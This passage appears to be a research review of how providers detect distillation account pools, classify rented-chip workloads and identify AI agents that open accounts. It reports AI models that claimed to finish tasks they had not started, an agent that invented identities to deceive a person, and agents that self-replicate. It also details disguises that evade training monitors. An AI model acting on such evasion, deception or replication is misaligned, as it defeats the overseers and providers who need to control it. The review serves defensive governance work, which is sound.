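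Khilar built a small test service with 742 keys, some used by simulated people and others by pools that ran common dispatching software. The method started with 20% of a pool's keys and 20 minutes of traffic. For four kinds of pool, the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen key from the pool above a randomly chosen unrelated key was between 0.92 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guesswork. It did worse on other kinds of pool, and in an earlier run it did no better than guesswork on one kind.

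Even a good ranking can produce many mistakes when unrelated customers greatly outnumber the pool. With a ranking quality of 0.95 and 3,000 unrelated accounts, an average of 150 of them rank above a typical member of the pool. In the earlier run with 703 keys, Khilar selected the top-ranked keys, taking as many as the pool contained. For three simulated campaigns, between 29% and 72% of the selected keys belonged to the pool. A reviewer could work with such a list, but a provider that banned everyone on it would ban many innocent customers.

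### Three hours of real traffic

Khilar then used logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs open AI models for its customers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes these logs, which cover a year and, by Khilar's count, 6.12 billion requests. They record each request's start and finish times and which account sent it, with the accounts' identities removed. Khilar used one hour of the logs to prepare and two previously unseen hours for the final test. Between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts were active in each hour.

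The logs do not show which accounts belong to abusers, so Khilar added eleven simulated pools to each hour. The method correctly identified the type of dispatcher for ten of the eleven every time. Starting from 20% of a pool's accounts, it again ranked the rest with scores of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for the same four kinds. It flagged at most 8 of every 200 randomly chosen groups of real accounts.

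A search through all accounts, with no known accounts to start from, missed the simulated pool in all three hours. The time such a search needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Khilar's laboratory results suggested that finding a strongly patterned pool among 100,000 keys would take about 3.4 hours. Real traffic was noisier and required windows about 2.8 times as long, which raises the estimate to nearly ten hours.

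The search did find a group of accounts that Khilar had not planted. In the first hour, 46 real accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If the same requests had been assigned at random, the counts would typically have ranged from about 160 to 215. The timing pattern also pointed to a single shared list of keys, and the method classified the group as a relay that uses its accounts in strict rotation. In another hour, Khilar found a second relay of 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search had missed this relay, which appeared only in a later search limited to busy accounts.

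The agreement between timing and request counts is good evidence that one piece of software fed each group, but it is not evidence of abuse. Open-source programs that manage API keys offer this kind of rotation, and a platform for open models may not object to it. Khilar could not see who ran the accounts and did not claim that they were abusive. A third group looks more like the work of a researcher comparing models on one set of questions. Its sixteen accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, and each account used a different model.

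### How much weight the experiments can bear

Both studies come from the same independent researcher, Khilar, who built the campaigns, the monitors and the tests, and so had many opportunities to favour a method without meaning to. Khilar reduced this risk by writing down predictions before each run and publishing all the outcomes. In the study of questions, 75 of 184 predictions held, 30 held in part, 74 failed and 5 could not be tested. In the timing study, 52 of 68 held. The published failures make the record more believable, and some, such as the failed search on Chutes, are among the most useful results for a provider.

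The experiments cover few weeks and hours. During the design stage, the second version of the question monitor raised no false alarm in 960 tests, which would put its true rate below 0.3% if the tests were independent. They came from only 24 weeks, however, and tests from the same week resemble each other, so Khilar counts weeks instead and puts the upper limit at about 12%. A measure of how much honest accounts resemble each other also roughly doubled between the design weeks and the 17 later ones, so a provider would have to repeat the measurement on its own traffic.

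Khilar also simulated campaigns that tried to evade each kind of monitor. Some succeeded, often by accepting less useful answers or slower work.

### The company that resembles a campaign

In every laboratory run, the timing method put the honest company with ten keys in the same class as a distillation campaign that used the same kind of dispatcher. Given two of the company's keys, the method found the other eight with a ranking quality of 1.00, higher than for any of the campaigns.

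A more active test doesn't remove the confusion. For each request, the provider can toss a secret coin and, on heads, delay the end of the answer by 0.15 seconds. If a worker waits for that answer before sending its next question through another key, that question also arrives late after heads. Because the provider tossed the coins itself, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the same pattern. In Khilar's runs, the test made no false links in 50 groups of simulated people, but it linked the two halves of the company's pool as strongly as those of a campaign. The test showed that the keys shared software, which was true of both the company and the campaign.

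Khilar tried a similar experiment with usage limits, slowing down a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moved to other accounts. The test flagged every simulated campaign that moved its work, but in 82% to 98% of runs it also flagged an honest team that moved its work.

How many of the alarms are correct therefore depends on the number of honest pools. Khilar calculated how many would be correct for a search that starts without known accounts and finds every pool.

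| Honest pools for each campaign | Share of alarms that are correct | Pools to review for each campaign found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 101 |

Keys that belong to one billing account don't count as honest pools here, so the company would be safe if it had registered all ten keys under its own name. The risk is to people whose accounts have no visible connection, such as colleagues who signed up separately and later shared their keys. Each of the three hours on Chutes contained one group of real accounts used in rotation, but nobody outside the platform knows which column of the table those groups belong in.

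Khilar recommends using timing only after an alarm that concerns distillation itself, and having a person review the result. This avoids most of the problem in the table, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the first alarm. If the question monitor flags three accounts of a company that is testing a model on maths problems, timing will probably lead the provider to the company's other accounts as well. The company could then lose all of its keys because of one false alarm.

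## Experiments on recognising how rented chips are used

A customer who rents chips runs its own software on them and sends the provider no prompts, so the provider cannot compare prompts across accounts. But it supplies the electricity and the network, and can measure how the customer uses both. Researchers have tested whether such measurements show how much computing a customer does, and whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Their methods often work well in the laboratory. None of the experiments tried to tell harmful use from harmless use, which is harder because the same computation can serve either purpose.

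### What a provider can measure

In late 2023 and early 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small. They learned that providers often already collect detailed readings from machines, mainly to run their services more efficiently. The table lists some readings they considered useful.

| Reading | What it can suggest | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and how they are linked | Tens of thousands of closely linked chips suggest training of a very large model | Yes, from the order |
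| Traffic between machines | Regular exchanges suggest one job spread over many machines | Some do |
| Share of each chip's capacity in use | Steady use suggests training; uneven use suggests a model answering requests | Some do |
| Operations counted by number format | Low-precision numbers suggest AI rather than most scientific work | Rarely for individual customers |

Providers can't easily read the chips' activity when they rent out "bare metal", a whole machine with none of the provider's software on it. They can still measure its power use and network traffic.

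### Measuring the amount of computing

A provider can estimate a customer's total computing from its rental records or from counters on the chips. The total is only an upper limit on the computing used for any single job. A laboratory that rents a thousand chips for a week could use the same amount of computing to train one large model, train twenty small ones or run a chatbot.

An outside inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's records might have only a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing such a meter could miss. A chip's power draw is roughly *rF* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the remaining power, such as idle power and cooling. The meter shows only the sum, and the operator can change *r*, which depends on the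 number format, the voltage and where the chip keeps its data. A little computing at a high *r* can therefore draw as much power as a lot at a low *r*.

Suppose an operator declares 10^20 operations, each of which could plausibly have used between 1.0 and 1.4 trillionths of a joule. If each used 1.0, the inspector would still have to accept a reading 40 million joules higher than the energy those operations used. If hidden operations used 0.8 trillionths of a joule each, the operator could run 5 × 10^19 of them with that extra energy, half as many as it declared.

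On Nvidia's A100 chips, an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to up to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work may use a simpler one that the chip processes faster. Hiding that much may not be possible, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. The upper limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest conditions studied, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. A cloud provider is better placed than this inspector because it owns the machines and can count chips and hours itself.

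### Crypto-mining, the older problem

Researchers were looking for hidden crypto-mining years before they built classifiers for hidden AI training. Many cryptocurrencies reward the first computer to find an input that produces an output below a target value. Since there is no shortcut, a mining program repeats the same calculation on one input after another for as long as it runs, which makes it a good candidate for detection.

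Gangwal and colleagues (2019) tried to detect cryptocurrency mining with hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor, such as the instructions it carries out. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that Gangwal's team trained standard classifiers on these counts. Gangwal's team predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their activity, but would earn less. The lost profit deters miners less when they use a stolen cloud account, because the victim pays for the chips and even slow mining earns something.

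A correct mining alarm doesn't establish abuse. A customer may mine on machines it pays for if the provider's terms allow it, and the chips give the same readings when a thief starts the program. The provider has to find out whether the account holder authorised the mining, which it can do by asking.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

A model answers a question with a forward pass, which turns the input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's numbers should change, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. But a provider doesn't know how much text its customer processes, so it can't identify training from high energy use alone.

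Rahman and Tajdari looked for more specific patterns by running 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, and 40 inference workloads, which use a finished model. They also ran 16 or 19 other programs (the paper gives both numbers), including crypto-mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The tests covered nine types of Nvidia chip. The chips' built-in monitoring software reported nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the chip. Collecting these readings did not measurably slow the work.

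A random forest classified 30-second stretches of these readings with 98.2% accuracy, counting ordinary and disguised jobs together. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If 10,000 customers said they only ran finished models and 100 of them secretly trained models, the classifier would at those rates flag about 99 of the 100 and 303 of the others, so about three in four alarms would be wrong.

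The classifier needed to follow the readings over time. In a separate test of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 had a balance between computation and memory traffic within the range typical of training, so a rule based on that balance alone would have flagged them as training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught from none to all of the disguised jobs, depending on the disguise. Once it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every job of that kind. A real evader may use a disguise that the provider has never seen, so the more informative test left each of the 20 families of disguise out of training in turn. The classifier detected an average of 92.2% of jobs from the omitted family, or 95.2% without the two families designed with inside knowledge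 of the classifier. It detected 42.6% for the harder of those two.

Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them even when it had not been trained on the disguise. Chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive ways. Some disguises could also be detected from outside the chip because they kept the computer's main processor busy. On one desktop computer, the power drawn at the wall socket exceeded the chip's reported power by 180 to 230 watts for four kinds of disguise, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

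Collecting more detailed readings can slow a customer's work too much to be practical. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, uses 24 performance counters to distinguish families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the tool that reads these counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours.

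### Recognising training from the power cable

Whoever controls a machine can falsify its software readings. This is a small risk when the provider controls the machine and the customer only rents it, but a serious one when a government inspects the data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore used a physical side channel, which is information that leaks from a machine through effects such as its power draw or magnetic field, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current about ten million times a second.

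The experiment used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open AI models and 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models not in its training data, whereas always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Cutting the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only to about 95%, so the method may not need such a fast sensor.

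The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory and the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the depth of the drop as 1 minus the ratio of the lowest 20-millisecond average current to the median current, so a fall to 32% of the median gives a depth of 0.68. An idle chip also draws less current, but they could exclude it because its signal contains more high-frequency noise.

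They next assumed a hostile operator and used another 680 recordings to test four ways of disguising training. The table shows how much of the disguised training the classifier detected, as 95% ranges across the 17 models.

| | Trained on ordinary recordings only | Also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest disguise | 100% | 100% |
| Two intermediate disguises | 74–92% and 80–100% | 100% and 99–100% |
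| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with a rule that looks for the drop | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The bottom row probably overstates the rule's performance a little. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had held back. However, the disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same training.

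The published classifiers did less well in another laboratory test on the same type of chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two of them to new recordings of a much smaller model. The version trained on disguises mistook every stretch of prompt reading for training. The other version made that mistake on only 2.4% of those stretches, but it completely missed one training job that shared the chip with inference. A provider could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

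### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson's alternative needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the chip's current during that work, and a monitor then flags any current that looks different. In the experiment, the declared work was a small model reading prompts and generating text, plus idle time. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of hidden training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

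The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the chip was idle. The chip was active for only about half an hour, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during active work.

The method also depends heavily on its reference recordings. In one test, the monitor was trained only on recordings of text generation, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idle time. The idle recordings pushed the threshold so high that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An inspector could detect this failure by running a known training job and checking that the monitor reacts, although a job that is too easy to spot may not reveal a partial failure.

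An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, since scientific calculations set off the monitor just as training did. Heim and colleagues had proposed a similar process for the largest cloud customers, in which the provider asks what the chips are for, compares the answer with an automatic classification and investigates unclear cases. That seems practical for a company that runs one chatbot for months, but a start-up that tries a new program every day would have to declare each one or face repeated questions.

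An inspector may also want to test a chip when neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues sent calculations to a chip and timed the answers. The answers came later when the chip was also running a language model, and a larger model caused a longer delay. They also stored random data in the chip's fast memory and requested calculations that needed it at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free the memory, the answer arrives late. Both tests can show that a chip or its memory is occupied, but not whether the other work is training. Continuous testing also uses a lot of power.

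### From one chip to a cloud

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in one machine, and the two studies of supply current tested one chip. Many providers divide machines, and sometimes single chips, among several customers, so the readings mix several jobs together. Monfared and colleagues point out that the software that divides chips also hides low-level measurements. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test services that answer many users at once, although this is one of the most common uses of rented chips.

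A power meter for a whole building could cover many machines. Chips that train one model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data with two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of jobs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

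The simulation gave the main job 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. In a cloud data centre with hundreds of customers, the others could easily mask one customer's power cycle, so the provider would probably have to meter each large customer's machines separately. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

Classifiers often worked on types of chip they had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. A classifier trained on a single type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but one trained on a consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on them. All the chips came from Nvidia, so a provider that rents out chips of its own design would need new recordings. The patterns also change as training methods change.

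Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a research computing centre. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a cloud provider reports its findings to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari consider their method good for privacy because it needs no access to code, data or models. That is reasonable for a method that takes nine readings a second, but finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of AI models from chips' physical emissions, and other work that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. Heim and colleagues want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and how they use it.

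A customer can also split a job among providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical for the largest models. If each new generation needs ten times as much computing as the last, and the reporting threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. The argument doesn't apply to much lower limits, such as the American threshold for remote access to chips, where two or three providers could be enough. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount. A customer that trains part of a model with each of several providers in turn would stand out by its speed.

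### What a workload label leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would only identify the type of job, such as training, inference or mining, and not who benefits or why. A company distilling a rival's model still has to train its own model on the answers it has collected, and on rented chips that job would probably look like any other company's training. A Singaporean firm would produce the same readings whether it trained a model for its own use or for a Chinese laboratory. So would two customers running the same open model, one to draft newsletters and the other to write fraudulent emails.

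The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can now make a finished model more capable by using more compute during inference. A provider that looks only for training would miss this. If training and inference also become more technically similar, classifiers may be less able to tell them apart.

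A label is most useful for the comparison Egan and Heim proposed, between what a customer said it would do and what its usage looks like. A mismatch may still have a harmless cause. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp describe a test on recommender systems, so their results don't show whether a data centre could check a customer's claim to the recommender-system exemption in the American rule on remote access.

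## AI agents that open accounts and rent compute

A customer renting compute may itself be software, such as a model that copies itself. Egan and Heim hoped to stop such models by having providers check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An AI model is not a legal entity, so it could pass this check only with an invented identity or someone else's. The check therefore depends on providers recognising false or borrowed identity documents.

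Egan and Heim's own scheme would probably miss a runaway model that copies itself, because running the copies takes a tiny fraction of the computing at which the scheme's thorough checks begin. They also left the computing used to run finished models outside the scope of their paper, though they noted that governments might oversee it later. A runaway model would therefore face at most the scheme's light checks.

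### Could a model get through sign-up?

In April 2025, *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how close AI models were to spreading across the internet without help. To do this, a model would have to obtain its own weights, get the money or computing power to run copies, install itself on new machines, and keep its access while evading human control. The researchers turned these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 65 or 86 tasks in all (the institute gives both numbers), and tested seven leading models on them, using simulated cloud companies and payment firms where possible.

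In one family of tasks, models had to sign up for an AWS account, including simulated email and text-message verification, and in another they had to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check with a made-up identity document. The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and renting machines of a suitable size. They failed the KYC check completely and struggled to install copies of themselves that would keep running.

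The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when tested only on the hardest versions. The score, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93^10). This is a sensible measure of the worst case because an operator can try again. But at a real cloud company, nine failed sign-ups might attract attention before the tenth succeeded.

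The test could have overstated the models' abilities, because simulated services are simpler than real ones. It could also have understated them, because some models noticed the simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had not started. The institute argued that a model probably can't replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and that even then it might fail to combine them. It also expected results on the identity check to improve substantially as image generators got better.

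By summer 2025, two models had scored above 60% on 11 of the 20 families, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, while the best model of early 2023 had scored below 5%. These averages don't show how the newer models did on the identity check. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found models strong at obtaining computing power and uneven at the other tasks, but it relied on the institute's results for two older models, so it is not independent confirmation.

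*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, judged autonomous replication "weakly implausible" for the models tested in RepliBench, but "weakly plausible" based on a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that used fewer but more complete scenarios. Neither study tested whether a model could replicate for a sustained period against realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and avoid detection. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then, so the results are limited evidence of what current models can do.

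More recent incidents and experiments suggest that a simple sign-up form does little to stop AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that invented online identities to try to deceive a real person in July 2026, during a security test with some safeguards switched off. Account checks also do nothing to stop an agent that breaks into other people's machines instead of renting its own, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) showed that agents can do this in tests.

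### Agents that open accounts for their owners

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that today's agents typically run on computing power that a person provides, but predicts that some will fund themselves in the near future. In 2026, several companies made it easier for agents to open accounts and buy services for their owners.

*Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes one such system, Stripe Projects, which Cloudflare designed with the payments company Stripe.

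1. A person logs in to Stripe and tells an agent what to build.
2. The agent reads a catalogue of services and chooses one.
3. Stripe vouches for the person's identity. If the person's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it has one, Cloudflare asks the person to give the agent access.
4. Cloudflare issues a credential that the agent can use to run software.
5. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider.

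The person has to accept Cloudflare's terms and, if Stripe doesn't have a payment method, add one. The agent can do everything else. It never opens a sign-up page, so there are no mouse movements or typing rhythm to check, and nobody needs to detect that the customer is using software.

Identification depends on how well Stripe knows the person. In its *Developer Terms for Stripe Projects*, Stripe (2026) lists the information it may give the provider as the customer's name, email address, Stripe account number and payment token. Stripe reserves the right to verify customers' identity but doesn't promise to do it. In its announcement, Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's place, and sets no minimum standard for such platforms' identity checks. If a platform asked only for an email address, the provider would learn very little about who the customer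 is.

Stripe's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for everything the agent buys, including purchases that the customer never authorised, that exceeded the agent's authority, or that resulted from a bug or an AI model's mistake. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The terms rely on the concept of an "electronic agent" in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted. Stripe defines an agent as any software that acts as the customer's delegate in a transaction, so simple scripts count as well as AI models. Customers must also confirm that they are acting as a business or professional, not as a consumer.

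These terms make a person responsible for every purchase, as Egan and Heim wanted, but they mainly settle who pays. If an agent attacks a hospital from a rented server, the terms don't bind the hospital, which never agreed to them, and investigators still need to know that the name on the account is real. The spending limit is more useful against an agent that has gone wrong. A start-up's agent that buys from five providers can spend at most $500 a month unless somebody raises the limits.

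Stripe Projects does not yet cover the largest cloud companies. *Stripe Projects Opens Cloud Infrastructure Buying To AI Agents* (Manic, 2026) lists the launch partners as Cloudflare, Vercel and Netlify, none of which is a general-purpose cloud like AWS. Manic also reports that the sellers learn which agent is acting, but neither Cloudflare's announcement nor Stripe's terms mention this. Stripe has since added support for more agents, including Hermes, an open-source agent that anyone can run and modify.

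Some newer services may not require an account with the seller. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a system in which an agent pays a small fee in a digital currency tied to the dollar each time it uses a service. The system is open only to selected American buyers and sellers. Such a payment shows only that somebody had the money, so the seller would need another way to identify the payer. Cloudflare had already announced a possible solution in August 2026, a tool that lets merchants confirm that an agent is acting for a particular person (Roberts, 2026, *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*).

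### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is the most developed method for agents to sign their requests to websites. It builds on an existing internet standard for signing web messages. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote this draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards.

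1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. Whenever the agent contacts a website, it uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the website's name, the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.
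4. The website decides how to treat requests from that address, for example by limiting how many it accepts per hour.

Any website can do this without an earlier agreement with the operator. A valid signature proves that the signer held a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. It also doesn't prove that an AI model is involved, because a script can use the same key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

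If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who observes it can reuse it for other requests to that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, but it provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the address where it is published, but websites may still accept it until they refresh their stored copies.

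For a cloud company, the more important limit is that a signature usually identifies a product, not its user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a person, because websites could then track that person. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs with keys that identify the service, so an honest customer and a reseller who both use it present equally valid signatures.

An operator can also abandon one address and publish a new key at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A good record at one address can earn an agent better treatment, but a ban does little to stop an abuser who can get a new address cheaply.

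### Delegation from a person to an agent

A provider needs a different kind of credential to learn whom an agent represents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their airline bookings.

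Suppose a laboratory wants its agent to rent chips. A manager logs in to an identity service, which issues an ID token with information about the manager. The manager registers the agent there, and the service issues the agent its own ID token, which may also describe the agent's abilities and limits. The manager then signs a delegation token, which refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do and when its permission ends. The cloud company checks with the identity service that the tokens are genuine before it accepts the order.

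The delegation proves to any company that trusts the identity service that the holder of the manager's login gave the agent these powers. The proof is only as strong as the login. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account as well as to a stronger digital identity, so a delegation from an email address created five minutes ago could be valid. An agent that obtained the manager's login and signing key could also grant itself permission.

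The limits in the token are most reliable when they concern resources. Ordinary software can enforce "at most 100 chips until Friday", even if somebody tricks the agent into asking for more. A limit on the task, such as "only for weather research", is much harder to enforce because the provider cannot see what the customer's software does. South and colleagues therefore recommend building on precise resource limits. They suggest that a language model could translate a person's plain instructions into these limits for the person to review, but they left testing the translation's reliability to future work. The agent could also ask the person to approve each unusual action, though people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

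Expiry dates on agents' permissions would help with runaway agents. If every permission lapsed after 30 days and the cloud company then stopped the rental, an agent whose owner had forgotten about it could keep its machines for a month at most. Stripe's terms instead leave it to the customer to end the agent's permission.

A central identity service may learn about every company that an agent deals with. South and colleagues describe an alternative, verifiable credentials, which let a customer reveal only the facts that a transaction requires. A firm might prove that its headquarters are outside the countries covered by an export rule without disclosing its list of directors. This protects privacy, but developers would have to do more work to provide well-tested ways to renew and cancel the credentials.

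### Identifying one agent or one person

A signature that covers a whole product is of little use when one of its users causes harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that other parties could use to look up information about that instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let it stop one program without shutting down the rest.

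If three hundred sessions of the same assistant opened cloud accounts and one of them launched an attack, the cloud company could report that session's identifier to the assistant's maker. The maker might know which customer started the session, giving investigators a lead. The identifier alone is weak evidence, because someone could steal it or attach it to another agent. An operator running an open model on private machines could leave the identifier out, unless cloud companies refused to serve agents without one.

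Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that a trusted institution, such as a government, give each person a credential that proves to a website that the holder is a real person without revealing a name. Each person could get only one credential from the same issuer. A website could recognise a credential it had seen before, but two websites couldn't compare their records to track the same person.

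A provider could use a personhood credential to limit free accounts to one per person, which would make a large account pool more expensive. It couldn't use the credential to apply sanctions or export rules, because it wouldn't know who the person was. Companies would need another form of verification, because only individual people can hold the credential. The credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it now, and its holder could hand it to an agent. South and colleagues propose combining personhood credentials with delegation, so that a holder could openly authorize an agent and the agent could show that it acts for a verified human.

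### Valid credentials and forbidden uses

Each of these credentials can be genuine even when the customer is breaking the rules, for example when a relay resells access through forty accounts against the provider's terms.

| Credential | What the relay could present | What the provider would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | A key published at the relay's own address | Which requests came from a holder of that key |
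| Delegation | Permission from the relay's owner | Which login approved the software |
| Agent identifier | An identifier for each session | Which session to ask about after an incident |
| Personhood credential | The credentials of forty willing people | That forty real people obtained them |

None of these credentials would tell the provider about the resale, because they describe the sender or the sender's authority, not what happens to the answers. They would still be useful once the provider discovered the resale by other means. For example, if all forty accounts depended on one owner's delegation, the provider could close them together and recognise the owner's next application. An owner who expected this would have a reason not to present a delegation unless the provider demanded it.

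### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the documentation of 30 agents in 2025 and found that few identified themselves. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local internet connections. The index covers companies' documentation, not the traffic each product sends, so it doesn't show what share of agents' visits carried a signature.

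Adoption may have grown since then, and Cloudflare now has a programme for agents that sign their requests. But most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested still did not sign, and the researchers consider voluntary systems ineffective against agents that choose not to identify themselves. Providers have to look for traces those agents leave, such as mouse movement.

Meunier and Major warn that a website learns nothing from a missing signature, because most web requests don't have one. A website would learn somewhat more if signing became common among honest agents. Suppose agents make 10,000 visits to a sign-up page, 100 of them abusive, and 5% of the abusive visits are signed. If half of the honest visits are signed, 95 of the 5,045 unsigned visits are abusive, or 1.9%. If 95% of the honest visits are signed, 95 of the 590 unsigned visits are abusive, or 16%. Even then, about five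 in six unsigned agent visits would be honest, and the provider would first have to separate the agents from the people using the same page, whose browsers don't sign requests either.

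## What providers report from live traffic

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated account pools, recruited students and chips in laboratories. In 2026, some providers published what they had found about real abusers. Their reports show that very large account pools exist and that companies have closed many of them. The reports reveal much less about how well detection works, because a provider can count only the accounts it has caught and has good reason to hide its methods from abusers.

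### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said that together they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic says it traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
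| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, agents that operate a computer | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, the company's published product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a request, other than its text. Anthropic also used IP addresses for all three companies and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

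The totals come to roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but an account would need about five months to send that many at the rate Khilar simulated, about 33 questions a week. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, though, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. A per-account volume limit might therefore have caught some of Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the others.

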